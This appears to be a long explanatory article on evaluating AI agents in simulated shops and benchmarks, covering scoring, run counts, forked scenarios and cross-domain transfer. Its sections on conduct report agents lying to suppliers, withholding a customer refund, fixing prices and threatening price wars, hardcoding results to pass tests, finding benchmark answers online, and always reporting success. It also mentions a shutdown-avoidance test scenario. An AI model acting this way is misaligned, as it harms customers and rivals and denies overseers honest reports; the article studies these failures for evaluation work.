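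In 50 audits, the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to fix a program, but one of the tests was impossible to pass. Its instructions said not to change the tests. When Petri invented everything, the average win rate was 4.6%. When Petri could use real instructions, tool descriptions and code, the rate rose to 32.8%. The added realism made no significant difference to how often the target cheated.

Realism may still matter despite this result. The judge could still usually identify the simulated log, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real, or that it is a test. Their finding also covers one kind of cheating by one model. When they tried the older Sonnet 3.7, they saw a slight increase, well within the margin of error.

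Some situations look like tests even when the materials around them are real. In another scenario, the target learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with real materials, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario to be more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and real materials then added only about four points. The judge also treated genuine conversations as suspicious when they contained harmful requests.

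A request for a Nazi marching song could make a model suspect it is being tested, even in a perfect copy of the station. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 may have refused partly for this reason. But if the real request would also have made them suspicious, they would have refused it at the real station too, and the fork would still have predicted their behaviour correctly.

An agent that uses tools is harder to simulate because the simulation must also supply the tools' responses. OpenAI worked on this problem with about 120,000 coding sessions from its own employees. It had another model write the tools' responses so that the new model couldn't damage live systems. At first, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and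 read-only access to online services. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A forked shop could use similar materials, such as old supplier e-mails and till records. However, a supplier can't be copied like a program to reproduce the responses the original would give. The records also become less useful once the new model does something Luna didn't. If Luna bought candles and the new model orders board games, the records can't show how well the games would have sold.

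### One moment is one sample

The 25 trials per model all start from the same request at the same station. The results are therefore much stronger evidence of how a model handles that request than of how it handles offensive requests in general, which might involve a different song, a more persuasive listener or a false claim about the song's origin.

Statisticians have a formula for this. If an evaluator replays one moment *n* times, the replays are worth roughly

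n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent observations of the wider class of situations. Here ρ is the correlation between replays of the same moment. It is 0 if the moment makes no difference to what the model does, and 1 if the moment completely determines it. With 25 replays and an invented ρ of 0.5, the result is 25 / 13, or about two observations. Replaying 25 different requests once each would cost about the same in model fees and give 25, although the evaluator would need to find or write the other 24.

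The choice of moment can also bias a comparison between models. Andon Labs replayed this request because a Gemini model had already failed on it. If another Gemini model shares the same weakness, it will look worse than it would on a random selection of requests. Claude's agent once tried to resign on air, and a test forked from just before that moment might instead make Claude look less reliable than the other models.

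OpenAI avoids this problem by choosing messages at random, so its rates describe ordinary use. Andon Labs could similarly fork its businesses at random times and report those results separately from the replays of known failures. Outside researchers can use OpenAI's method to some extent without its private logs. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones.

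Random sampling is poor at finding rare failures, though. OpenAI says it can't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, even with its large supply of conversations. The San Francisco store made only a few hundred sales in its first months, so its history has few moments to sample. To test for rare but serious failures, an evaluator would have to write the dangerous request and insert it into a fork, which brings back the risk that the agent will recognize the test.

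## Scoring a run and comparing models

Suppose two agents have each run the same small shop for a few months, with these results (the figures are invented):

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Takings | $12,000 | $11,000 |
| Payments to suppliers | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| Unsold stock, at cost | $2,500 | $200 |
| Rent and wages | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Model fees | $200 | $1,400 |

If unsold stock counts towards the score, Agent A is ahead, with a gain of $6,500 against Agent B's $5,200. If only cash counts, B leads by $5,000 to $4,000. After rent and wages, which are the same for both, B has made $500 and A has lost $500. Once model fees are also deducted, A is ahead again, with a loss of $700 against B's $900.

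### Choosing the score

Counting stock toward a score is fair if it will sell. *AutoVend*, the simulation of 20 vending machines, counts every unexpired item at cost. In one run, the agent kept reordering the same bundle of 21 products, some of which had stopped selling. It ordered another 80 units of one of these when it already had 2,158 in its warehouse. The order didn't lower its score, because the cash turned into stock of the same value, but a score based on cash would have fallen immediately.

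Whether to deduct rent depends on the purpose of the test. An agent that didn't choose the premises shouldn't lose marks for an expensive lease, so profit before fixed costs is a better measure of its decisions. Andon Labs' chart of the café before and after it changed models uses this measure. But a café can do well on it and still go bankrupt, so an owner considering hiring an agent needs to know the profit after fixed costs.

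The model's fees are easy to forget because the agent usually doesn't pay them. At the San Francisco store, they were almost as large as the revenue. Vending-Bench 2 leaves them out of the final balance, where GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-6 Sol by $1,087. A run costs $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol, so subtracting fees reduces the lead to $381.

Fees also go out of date quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 has fallen by 80% since its release, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents on nine benchmarks by accuracy and cost. An evaluator should therefore publish the number of tokens used as well as the bill, so that readers can work out the cost at current prices.

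### A textbook rule against five agents

None of these scores shows whether the job was hard. A profit of $10,000 might be impressive, or it might be what anyone would make by refilling the machine every Monday. *AutoVend* helps because it includes a baseline that does little more than that.

One agent manages all 20 machines for 180 simulated days. The machines stand in workplaces, campuses, residential buildings, commercial venues such as hotels, and offices. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and can choose from 1,372 products. Goods take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and then someone has to carry them to the machines. Visiting a machine costs 35 yuan per day, however much the person does there. Products expire after 30 or 90 days, and the agent pays a 1,000-yuan fine for every expired item it sells.

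The simulator first calculates how attractive each product is on each machine:

attraction = base × √(share of the machine that is full) × min(1, units on the shelf / 5) × (price / reference price)^(−elasticity) × weather and holidays

Customers then choose among the products or buy nothing. Because of the square root, every product in a half-empty machine is about 29% less attractive. The base values come from six months of real sales on 99 machines. In a check on later weeks, the simulator's total sales were within 0.7% of the real total. The designers chose the price elasticities themselves and didn't check them against data.

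The baseline is a fixed procedure from inventory theory, with no language model involved. It estimates each product's demand, and how much that demand varies, from the last 30 days of sales. Then it decides how much to stock by comparing the cost of running out with the cost of having some left over. The standard formula, known as the newsvendor ratio, is

target = profit lost per missed sale / (profit lost per missed sale + cost per leftover unit)

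For example, suppose a drink earns 2 yuan when it sells and costs 0.50 yuan in storage and spoilage when it doesn't. The target is 2 / (2 + 0.50) = 0.8, so the machine should hold enough to meet demand in 80% of weeks. If weekly demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, that means about 48 units. If 15 are left on the shelf, the rule is to send 33 more. The rule also involves refilling the machines weekly, dropping products that sell badly, and trying small price changes to see which ones raise gross profit. It uses only information that is available to the agents.

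Five models each had three runs at their highest reasoning effort:

| Operator | Mean final net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Gain per dollar of model fees (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 | 34.09 | 1,117 |
| Inventory rule | 210.97 | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 | 16.70 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 | 27.20 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 | 11.33 | 3,235 |
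| Kimi K3 | 91.52 | 41.75 | 1,920 |

The rule multiplied the starting 40,000 yuan by five. All three of GPT-6.1 Sol's runs beat that result, and none of the other twelve runs did. Without the rule as a comparison, all five models would look successful, because every run finished with more money than it started with, and even Kimi K3 more than doubled the starting amount on average.

A fixed procedure automatically avoids some of the agents' mistakes. DeepSeek paid the 35-yuan fee to send someone to add four units to a campus machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the previous day's visit. GLM tried to send out more of a product than the warehouse held, corrected the mistake, and made the same one five days later.

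The rule had an advantage because its designers knew inventory theory and what kind of problem the simulator would pose, while the agents had to work out a strategy from a general description. The agents could query their records with SQL, a database language, but none of the benchmark's 18 tools runs programs, so an agent that knew the newsvendor formula couldn't code it and leave it running. The rule also can't read e-mail, so it couldn't deal with the lying suppliers of Vending-Bench 2. The result is therefore weak evidence about how agents would compare with a human shopkeeper, and *AutoVend* has no human baseline. It does show that most of these agents handled routine restocking worse than a method that has been in textbooks for decades.

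*AutoVend* also reports partial scores, which would rank the models very differently from net assets. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, came closest to the most profitable prices, and earned the most gross profit for each yuan tied up in goods, but it came fourth of the five models in net assets because it bought too little. Its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days. Buying little also helped its partial scores, because it had little stock to waste or misprice.

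GPT-6.1 Sol was by far the worst at pricing. It made about 30 yuan less per machine per day than it could have with the best prices for the goods it had, or around 109,000 yuan less over the run. It still won, probably in large part because it kept its machines 89% full with products people wanted. Partial scores like these help explain a result, but they are a poor way to rank models.

### Two ways to count the model's fees

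The last column of the table, gain per dollar of fees, ranks the models differently. DeepSeek gained almost 28 times as much per dollar as GPT-6.1 Sol, because GPT-6.1 Sol's fees were about 80 times DeepSeek's and its gain was 2.9 times as large.

For most owners, DeepSeek wouldn't be the sensible choice, despite its higher gain per dollar. Dividing each model's gain by its gain per dollar gives fees of roughly $240 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3 for DeepSeek. At about seven yuan to the dollar, GPT-6.1 Sol costs some 1,700 yuan more to run and brings in about 175,000 yuan more. Subtracting the fees instead of dividing by them leaves the ranking by net assets unchanged.

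Gain per dollar would be the right score for someone with a fixed budget for fees and an unlimited supply of vending machines. An owner with only 20 machines can't turn DeepSeek's efficiency into more profit, because the owner has no other machines to run with the $237 saved.

Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost, so they don't have to choose between the two calculations. They look for models on the "Pareto frontier", meaning roughly that no other model is both cheaper and more accurate. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of their nine benchmarks. In one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 was two percentage points less accurate than one that cost $171.

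If we do the same with the *AutoVend* results, DeepSeek, GLM and GPT-6.1 Sol are the only models left, because GLM cost less and had higher net assets than both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Kimi K3. Including the inventory rule also eliminates DeepSeek and GLM, since the rule has no model fees and earned more than either of them. That leaves only the rule and GPT-6.1 Sol.

### How many runs a comparison needs

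GLM finished 14,510 yuan ahead of DeepSeek on average. Each average comes from only three runs, so the gap may be luck. The usual way to judge is to compare it with its standard error, the amount by which such a gap typically varies by chance:

SE = √(σ₁² / n₁ + σ₂² / n₂)

Here σ is the standard deviation of a model's results and n is its number of runs. In thousands of yuan,

SE = √(16.70² / 3 + 27.20² / 3) ≈ 18.4

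The gap of 14.5 is smaller than its own standard error, so the results don't show which model is better. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, δ, at the usual 5% significance level would need

runs per model ≈ 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / δ² ≈ 38

Even this is a rough guide. A standard deviation estimated from three runs can easily be half the true value, or twice it.

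Confirming a larger gap takes far fewer runs. GPT-6.1 Sol finished 98,380 yuan ahead of the rule, about five times the standard error, which is convincing even with three runs.

DeepSeek's standard deviation is about a fifth of its average. If an agent that averages $10,000 in Vending-Bench 2 varied by the same proportion, its standard deviation would be $2,000. With five runs each, the difference between two such agents' averages would have a standard error of about $1,265, so a lead of $1,000 could easily be due to chance. Detecting that lead reliably would take about 63 runs per model, which would cost around $51,000 in fees for Astra alone.

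Giving every model the same simulated world, with the same weather and customers, can reduce noise. *AutoVend* did this, and the results still varied a lot. The rule's results, by contrast, changed by only about 1% across three different worlds. This suggests that most of the variation comes from the agents' decisions, which identical worlds can't remove. This variation is also a reason to publish the spread along with the average, since an owner who uses Kimi K3 gets the result of one run, not the mean of three.

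Many evaluators can't afford any repeat runs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, but they covered so many combinations of model, harness and task that they ran most combinations only once.

They also describe errors that repeating the runs would not fix. One hosting company began serving a newer version of a DeepSeek model under the old name, so results from before and after that day came from different models. When an agent hits a limit on how fast it may call a model and stops without reporting the problem, the benchmark records a wrong answer. And "high" reasoning effort means different things at different companies, so two models at the same nominal setting may do very different amounts of reasoning.

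### What agents did for the money

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 raised the Vending-Bench 2 record from $5,478 to $8,018. It did so partly by lying to a customer about a refund and misleading suppliers about its past purchases, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Claude World, a secondary account, reports that the agent told one supplier it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it had also been buying from others, and got 40% off. The same account says the agent's review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars.

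Petersson showed part of the log for one such refund, worth $3.50. The agent had told a customer called Bonnie that it would pay, but hadn't done so. It considered telling her that the payment was on its way, but rejected that as dishonest. It then considered not answering, decided to pay, and changed its mind because "every dollar matters".

Opus 4.6 also organized a price-fixing cartel in Vending-Bench Arena. Its successors Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved similarly. Opus 4.8 no longer lied but still joined cartels. In one game it raised its main drink prices by about 34% after an agreement. Andon Labs found that it often threatened a price war against agents that broke the agreed prices.

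Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose fixing prices in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted these proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 once called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting an agreement as "market stabilization". It also lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor, and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

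Five games are very few, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 games and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least this large would turn up about one time in ten, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many e-mails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but even allowing for this, it tried to coordinate more than twice as often.

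In the July games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and then undercut it by a cent. All three were paying $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol had promised that everyone would sell out at a profit, according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026). Over the whole series, however, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors anyway. Its refunds across six games totaled $8.54. If the typical refund was $3.50, like Bonnie's, it gave two or three refunds in six simulated years.

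TechFeed, a Japanese site, notes that Anthropic had announced days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true, because a developer's rate averages over many situations. In most of them the model probably has little to gain from deception, whereas in Vending-Bench a lie can get it a large discount.

Reports on this series also show how easily scores from different tests get mixed up. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes the three-way Arena contest and says that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechFeed attributes that figure to the solo test, where the agent had no rivals. In the Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

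The evidence on whether dishonesty helps an agent win is mixed. Fable 5 colluded most readily in its Arena series and came last. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 while playing fairly, but it relies on a post by Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5. A cartel raises an agent's profit only if the others keep to the agreed prices, and undercutting them by a cent can be more profitable. Lying to suppliers is more reliably profitable in this simulation because nobody checks the agent's claims against an invoice.

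### Scoring conduct from the logs

None of this appears in the final balance, so evaluators have to look for it in the logs. A single year of Vending-Bench 2 produces thousands of messages, so they have another language model read them. Kapoor and colleagues did this with a tool called Docent. They wrote a rubric for each kind of behaviour, listing the conditions a log must meet, and GPT-5 applied these rubrics to 1,634 logs from three benchmarks.

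They then checked samples of the flagged logs by hand and found that 87% to 100% of the flags were correct, depending on the rubric. For one rubric, they also compared GPT-5's judgements with Claude Sonnet 4's and found good agreement (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They didn't measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, because that would have meant searching long unflagged logs, so counts made this way may be too low.

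Some misconduct is easier to confirm in a simulated business because the simulator records every event. If an agent tells a supplier that it has a quote of $0.50 for chips, a program can search the agent's mail for that quote. If an agent promises a refund, the bank records show whether the agent paid it. To confirm a cartel, the evaluator can look for a proposal, an acceptance, and a price change soon afterwards.

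It is better to score what the agent did and use its written reasoning to find out why. Opus 4.6's reasoning went back and forth several times on whether to refund Bonnie's $3.50, and a rubric that flagged every mention of withholding a refund would have counted misconduct even if the agent had paid in the end. An agent that has lost an old promise from its context may leave a refund unpaid without intending to cheat, but Opus 4.6's reasoning clearly shows that it had not lost track of Bonnie's refund.

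Counts of misconduct also need a denominator. An agent that made forty agreements and broke eleven was more reliable than one that made a single agreement and broke it, even though it broke more. The accounts of the July series give the number of broken truces but not the number of agreements. A good report would give refunds paid as a share of refunds owed, and lies as a share of negotiations.

### What the scores missed on other benchmarks

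A score can hide what an agent did in other domains as well as in shops. The logs that Kapoor and colleagues examined came from 2025 models, but the problems they found aren't specific to that generation.

Some agents got the right answer without solving the task. On AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the web, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. On two science benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code so that it would pass the tests. Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's published score on one exam from 53.1% to 53.0% after better detection found three more instances of cheating.

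Wrong answers can also differ greatly in how much harm they would do. In a simulation of airline customer service, agents sometimes booked flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark would give the same score of zero to an agent that said it couldn't complete the booking, although a real customer would much prefer that to a charge on the wrong card.

Other failures weren't really the agent's fault. In roughly 40% or more of failed tasks, depending on the benchmark, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench's instructions also tell agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 followed this so strictly that it sometimes declined to answer when it had already found the right information, which lowered its score.

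Kapoor and colleagues' most expensive discovery was that the airline benchmark's official harness included questions from the test itself among the worked examples it shows the model before it starts. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this harness when they found the problem in the logs, which the accuracy figures alone would have given them no reason to check. They threw those results out.

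### When the more honest agent earns less

Opus 4.8 lied less than Opus 4.7 and made less money, so ranking models by balance puts the less honest one first. If an evaluator subtracts a penalty for each lie, the ranking depends on the size of the penalty, and the simulation gives no basis for choosing it. Suppose one agent earns $10,000 and tells 20 lies, while another earns $8,000 and tells two. The second agent ranks higher if the penalty is more than about $111 per lie.

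Reporting profit and conduct separately is more informative because readers can then decide how much dishonesty is acceptable for a given use. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes monitoring capabilities and misbehaviour as two categories on the company's real machines. For serious violations, such as price-fixing, an evaluator could also set a limit and publish a separate ranking of the runs that stayed within it.

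An evaluator can sometimes work out how much money an agent gained from misconduct. Unpaid refunds are easy to account for, because the evaluator can subtract what the agent owed. If Opus 4.6 did save hundreds of dollars this way, paying the refunds would still have left it with more than $7,000, well above the old record. The gain from lying to suppliers is harder to measure, since nobody knows what price an honest agent would have got. But in a simulation the evaluator can go back to the e-mail, replace the lie with a true statement, and see what the supplier offers. Repeating this for a sample of negotiations would give a fair estimate of how much of the balance came from lying.

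The gap between honest and dishonest agents also depends on the simulation's design. Complaints to the management had no effect in the July Arena games, and a supplier that doesn't check claims will reward an agent for inventing them. If customers who didn't get a refund stopped buying, or suppliers refused to deal with an agent they had caught lying, honesty might well become more profitable. A dishonest agent's lead in the current version is therefore weak evidence that it would earn more in a real shop.

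Evaluators could also run the same test twice, once with the usual instructions and once with a clear rule against lying, withholding refunds and fixing prices. The first version shows what an agent will do when its only stated goal is money. In the second, an agent that cheats in these ways has also disobeyed its instructions, and evaluators can compare the balances of the agents that comply, knowing that none of the money came from these practices.

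## Estimating how far ability carries over between domains

On two of the leaderboards in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved*, GPT-6 Astra solves 36.8% of a set of senior-level software tasks and 15.8% of 101 tasks that involve building financial models in spreadsheets. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 34.7% and 7.9%. Astra's finance score is less than half its software score, and Fable's is less than a quarter, but these ratios don't necessarily measure how much coding ability carries over to finance.

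The scores can't support that conclusion. The spreadsheet tasks may be harder, even for a skilled person. Both models built the spreadsheets in coding harnesses (Codex and Claude Code), which may not suit the work. A model might also understand the finance but lose marks because it doesn't know the tools for editing a spreadsheet.

### Matching the difficulty

A fair comparison needs the same agent, a suitable harness in each domain, and tasks of matched difficulty. The evaluator can't use the agent's own scores to judge difficulty, because that would be circular. The most common independent measure of difficulty is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task.

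METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a formula that connects this time to an agent's chance of success. If a task takes a person *t* minutes, then, leaving aside lucky guesses,

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β × log₂(h / t)])

Here *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

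Suppose an agent has a horizon of 100 minutes in both coding and bookkeeping. If the coding tasks take people 25 minutes and the bookkeeping tasks take 400, the formula gives scores of 77% and 23%, although the agent is equally good at both. Easy tasks can also hide a weakness. If the agent's bookkeeping horizon were 25 minutes but the bookkeeping tasks took people about six minutes, it would score 77% on bookkeeping too.

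### Coding agents in business software

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tests coding agents on business administration but lets them keep working through code. The test uses a fictional company set up in Odoo, a widely used program that keeps a firm's sales, stock, purchasing and staff records in one database. The agent's only tool was a command line where it could write and run scripts. It received login details and basic examples of five kinds of Odoo record, but no full documentation.

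In one task, a customer needs 40 office chairs within seven days for at most $12,000, and another needs 30 within ten days for at most $9,000. The agent has to divide the stock between them and order any missing chairs to be made. It must keep procurement costs low and the gross margin at 25% or more, without raising the list price. A program then checks the database to see whether the agent met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, linked the records properly and followed the company's rules.

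Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80% on the first ten scenarios, which were easy tasks such as creating an order or choosing the cheapest vendor. The team then added decisions and constraints, and tested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios ranging from easy to very hard. The agents' plans for the medium scenarios were workable but cost too much, and their plans for the hardest ones did not meet the constraints.

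Ivanov and colleagues describe four kinds of failure beyond poor planning:

- Crude shortcuts in code. One rule allowed orders only from American vendors. Odoo stores each vendor's country, but the agent's script checked whether the vendor's name contained words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst".
- Invented facts about the business. When asked to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage, an agent assumed that they must be in a fridge. It found no fridge in the database and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. They were in the warehouse.
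- Forgotten rules. An agent split up an employee's holiday although the policy required consecutive days.
- Overconfidence. The agents almost always reported success, whatever the result.

They attribute the overconfidence to Odoo giving an error message when a script uses a wrong field name but accepting an order that breaks company policy. Training on code rewards programs that run and pass their tests, so a coding agent may have learned to treat a script that runs as a finished job. This explanation is plausible but untested. A simple test would be to make Odoo reject orders that break the policy and see whether the agents then correct themselves.

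The results also show why an evaluator should test more than one level of difficulty in a new domain. Coding ability appears to carry over to business administration very well on the easy scenarios but hardly at all on the hardest. A small weakness can produce this pattern if a task requires many correct decisions. For example, a hypothetical agent might get 97% of decisions right in coding and 90% in business. It would succeed on 94% of coding tasks and 81% of business tasks that require two decisions, a gap of 13 points. On tasks that require ten decisions, the rates would be 74% and 35%, a gap of 39 points.

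However, it isn't clear how much of the decline comes from the change of domain. Agents do worse on hard coding tasks too, and the study has no matching set of coding tasks for comparison. The team also didn't time people on the scenarios, although they say that many of the hard ones would challenge a person without a computer's help. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle many more constraints before they fail.

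### Separating clumsy tool use from poor judgement

In the Odoo study, GPT-5's plans were at least as good as Sonnet 4.5's, but GPT-5 made more mistakes in its calls to Odoo and scored lower on all four checks. Its total score therefore understated its business judgement.

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, found a similar division when they read the logs of agents handling customer support for a simulated seller of computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the 150 tasks. Weaker models mostly failed at using the tools or planning. For example, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer ID when looking for customers in the gold loyalty tier. Several models searched for the brand "Vortex Labs", got no results because the database spelled it "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop didn't carry it, while Sonnet 4.5 tried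 another search.

The strongest models more often failed to draw an obvious inference. For example, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged in the "returns" category, but it missed one from a parent who wanted a refund for a child's purchase and mentioned that the package had arrived.

Better instructions or some practice with the tools might prevent mistakes like entering "gold" as an ID. Overlooking the return is more likely to be a case of an ability failing to carry over. An evaluator can therefore let the agent practise with the tools before the test begins, then use the logs to classify the remaining failures. This takes some judgement because, as Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge, the abilities overlap and even the best models occasionally misuse a tool.

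### Time horizons by domain

METR's 2025 comparison applied the time-horizon formula to nine existing benchmarks. For scientific questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer's graphical interface or a website were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

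Computer use shows how hard such a gap is to interpret. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, found that 75% of the failures it examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. A better clicking tool might therefore have closed much of the gap. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure, so METR doubts that clicking is the whole explanation.

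Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* uses OSWorld to illustrate how little a long time horizon in one domain guarantees in another. People complete about 73% of the benchmark's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best systems at the time completed a little over 40%, even though they could find information within seconds in texts that would take a person days to read.

Human time works as a yardstick only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the agent. METR checks this with the slope β, and excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. In video question answering, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a "horizon" of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure is misleading because a longer video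 doesn't necessarily take more steps to understand.

The reference also depends on what people are good at. Most office workers have clicked through menus for years, but few have practised contest mathematics, so an agent equally capable at both will look as if it has a short horizon on menus and a long one on mathematics. A ratio of horizons therefore measures how the agent's strengths differ from people's, and can't show whether the agent acquired a skill in one domain and carried it to another.

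The estimates are rough. For many benchmarks METR had only an overall score, so it assumed a β of 0.6 and solved for the horizon, and some of the human times are estimates. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it keeps current, METR still refers readers to the 2025 comparison and expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Its own tasks cover mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Once a model's software horizon is too long to measure, evaluators can give only a minimum for the ratio of that horizon to the model's horizon in any other domain.

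Nobody has published a time horizon for shopkeeping, and there is no natural measure of how long a year of trading would take a human. An evaluator could split the job into separate tasks, such as agreeing a price with a new supplier or writing next week's staff schedule, and measure how long experienced shopkeepers take on each. This would leave out the long-term coherence that Vending-Bench was designed to test, but it would show whether the agent is weaker at these tasks than at coding tasks of the same length.

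### Training in one world and testing in others

The most direct way to study transfer is to train a model in one domain and measure what happens to its performance in others. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models, but Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, did it with a small open one, Llama-3.1-8B, in four text-based environments:

- ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores by typing commands
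- WebShop, where it searches an online store for a product that fits a request
- Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes a box to a target without getting stuck
- SciWorld, where it carries out experiments in a laboratory

The model was trained with reinforcement learning on one environment at a time and tested on all four. Because it could barely do anything in SciWorld at first, these runs began with a warm-up on example attempts from every environment except Sokoban. The table shows success rates in percent. Bold figures are for the environment used in training, and each is the starting score plus the reported gain.

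| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

Training raised the score in the trained environment by 36 points on average, while all twelve scores in the other environments fell, by about four points on average. Scores sometimes fell much further in a version of the model without the warm-up, whose WebShop score dropped from 34.4% to 15.2% after training on ALFWorld.

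Training on ALFWorld reduced ability in other domains the most, and training on SciWorld reduced it the least. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the agent has to read at each step, which they measure in characters, and how much planning a task needs, which they estimate from the number of steps. ALFWorld's descriptions average 1,572 characters, while those in each of the other three environments average at least 2,851. WebShop tasks need the least planning by this estimate. Realism didn't seem to help, since training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle preserved more ability than training on realistic household chores.

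With only four environments, many other pairs of features would fit the ranking just as well. The size of the gain is an obvious alternative, because the model improved most on ALFWorld and least on SciWorld. To test this, the team trained longer on Sokoban and SciWorld. The Sokoban model's gain reached 68 points, more than the ALFWorld model's 61, but its average loss elsewhere was still smaller (4.7 points compared with 6.7), so the environment matters. The size of the gain seems to matter too, because the extra training increased the SciWorld model's average loss elsewhere from 2.2 points to 4.0.

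The team also changed one feature directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in half of the training attempts. The WebShop-trained model's scores in the other three environments then rose by a third in total, and its ALFWorld score reached 25.8%, above its starting score. The gains for models trained on ALFWorld and Sokoban were only 7% and 6%. Written step-by-step reasoning made a larger difference in some cases. The ALFWorld-trained model scored 30.5% on WebShop with it and 1.0% without it.

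These results measure forgetting more than transfer to new domains, because the model had already seen three of the four environments during the warm-up. A model with only 8 billion weights may also forget more easily than a much larger one that trains on many domains at once. The study is still a good reason not to assume that more training on long coding tasks will automatically make an agent better at running a shop.

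### Rating the demands of a task

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* compares whole environments, but two tasks in the same environment can require very different abilities. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) introduces ADeLe, a method that rates each task separately on 18 scales. These include attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other people's minds, several kinds of knowledge, and how unusual the task is.

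Each task gets a rating from 0 (negligible demand) to 5 or more on each scale. According to *Scales++* (2025), the language model GPT-4o assigns the ratings by following a detailed rubric for each scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version has 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks, with nearly 290,000 ratings in total.

Once a model has answered enough rated questions, its successes and failures form an ability profile, which shows roughly how high a demand it can meet on each scale. Evaluators can then predict whether it will succeed at a new task by rating the task on the same scales and comparing the ratings with the profile. For example, a model that can handle level 4 in logical reasoning but only level 2 in understanding other minds would probably solve a hard scheduling puzzle but miss that a supplier is bluffing.

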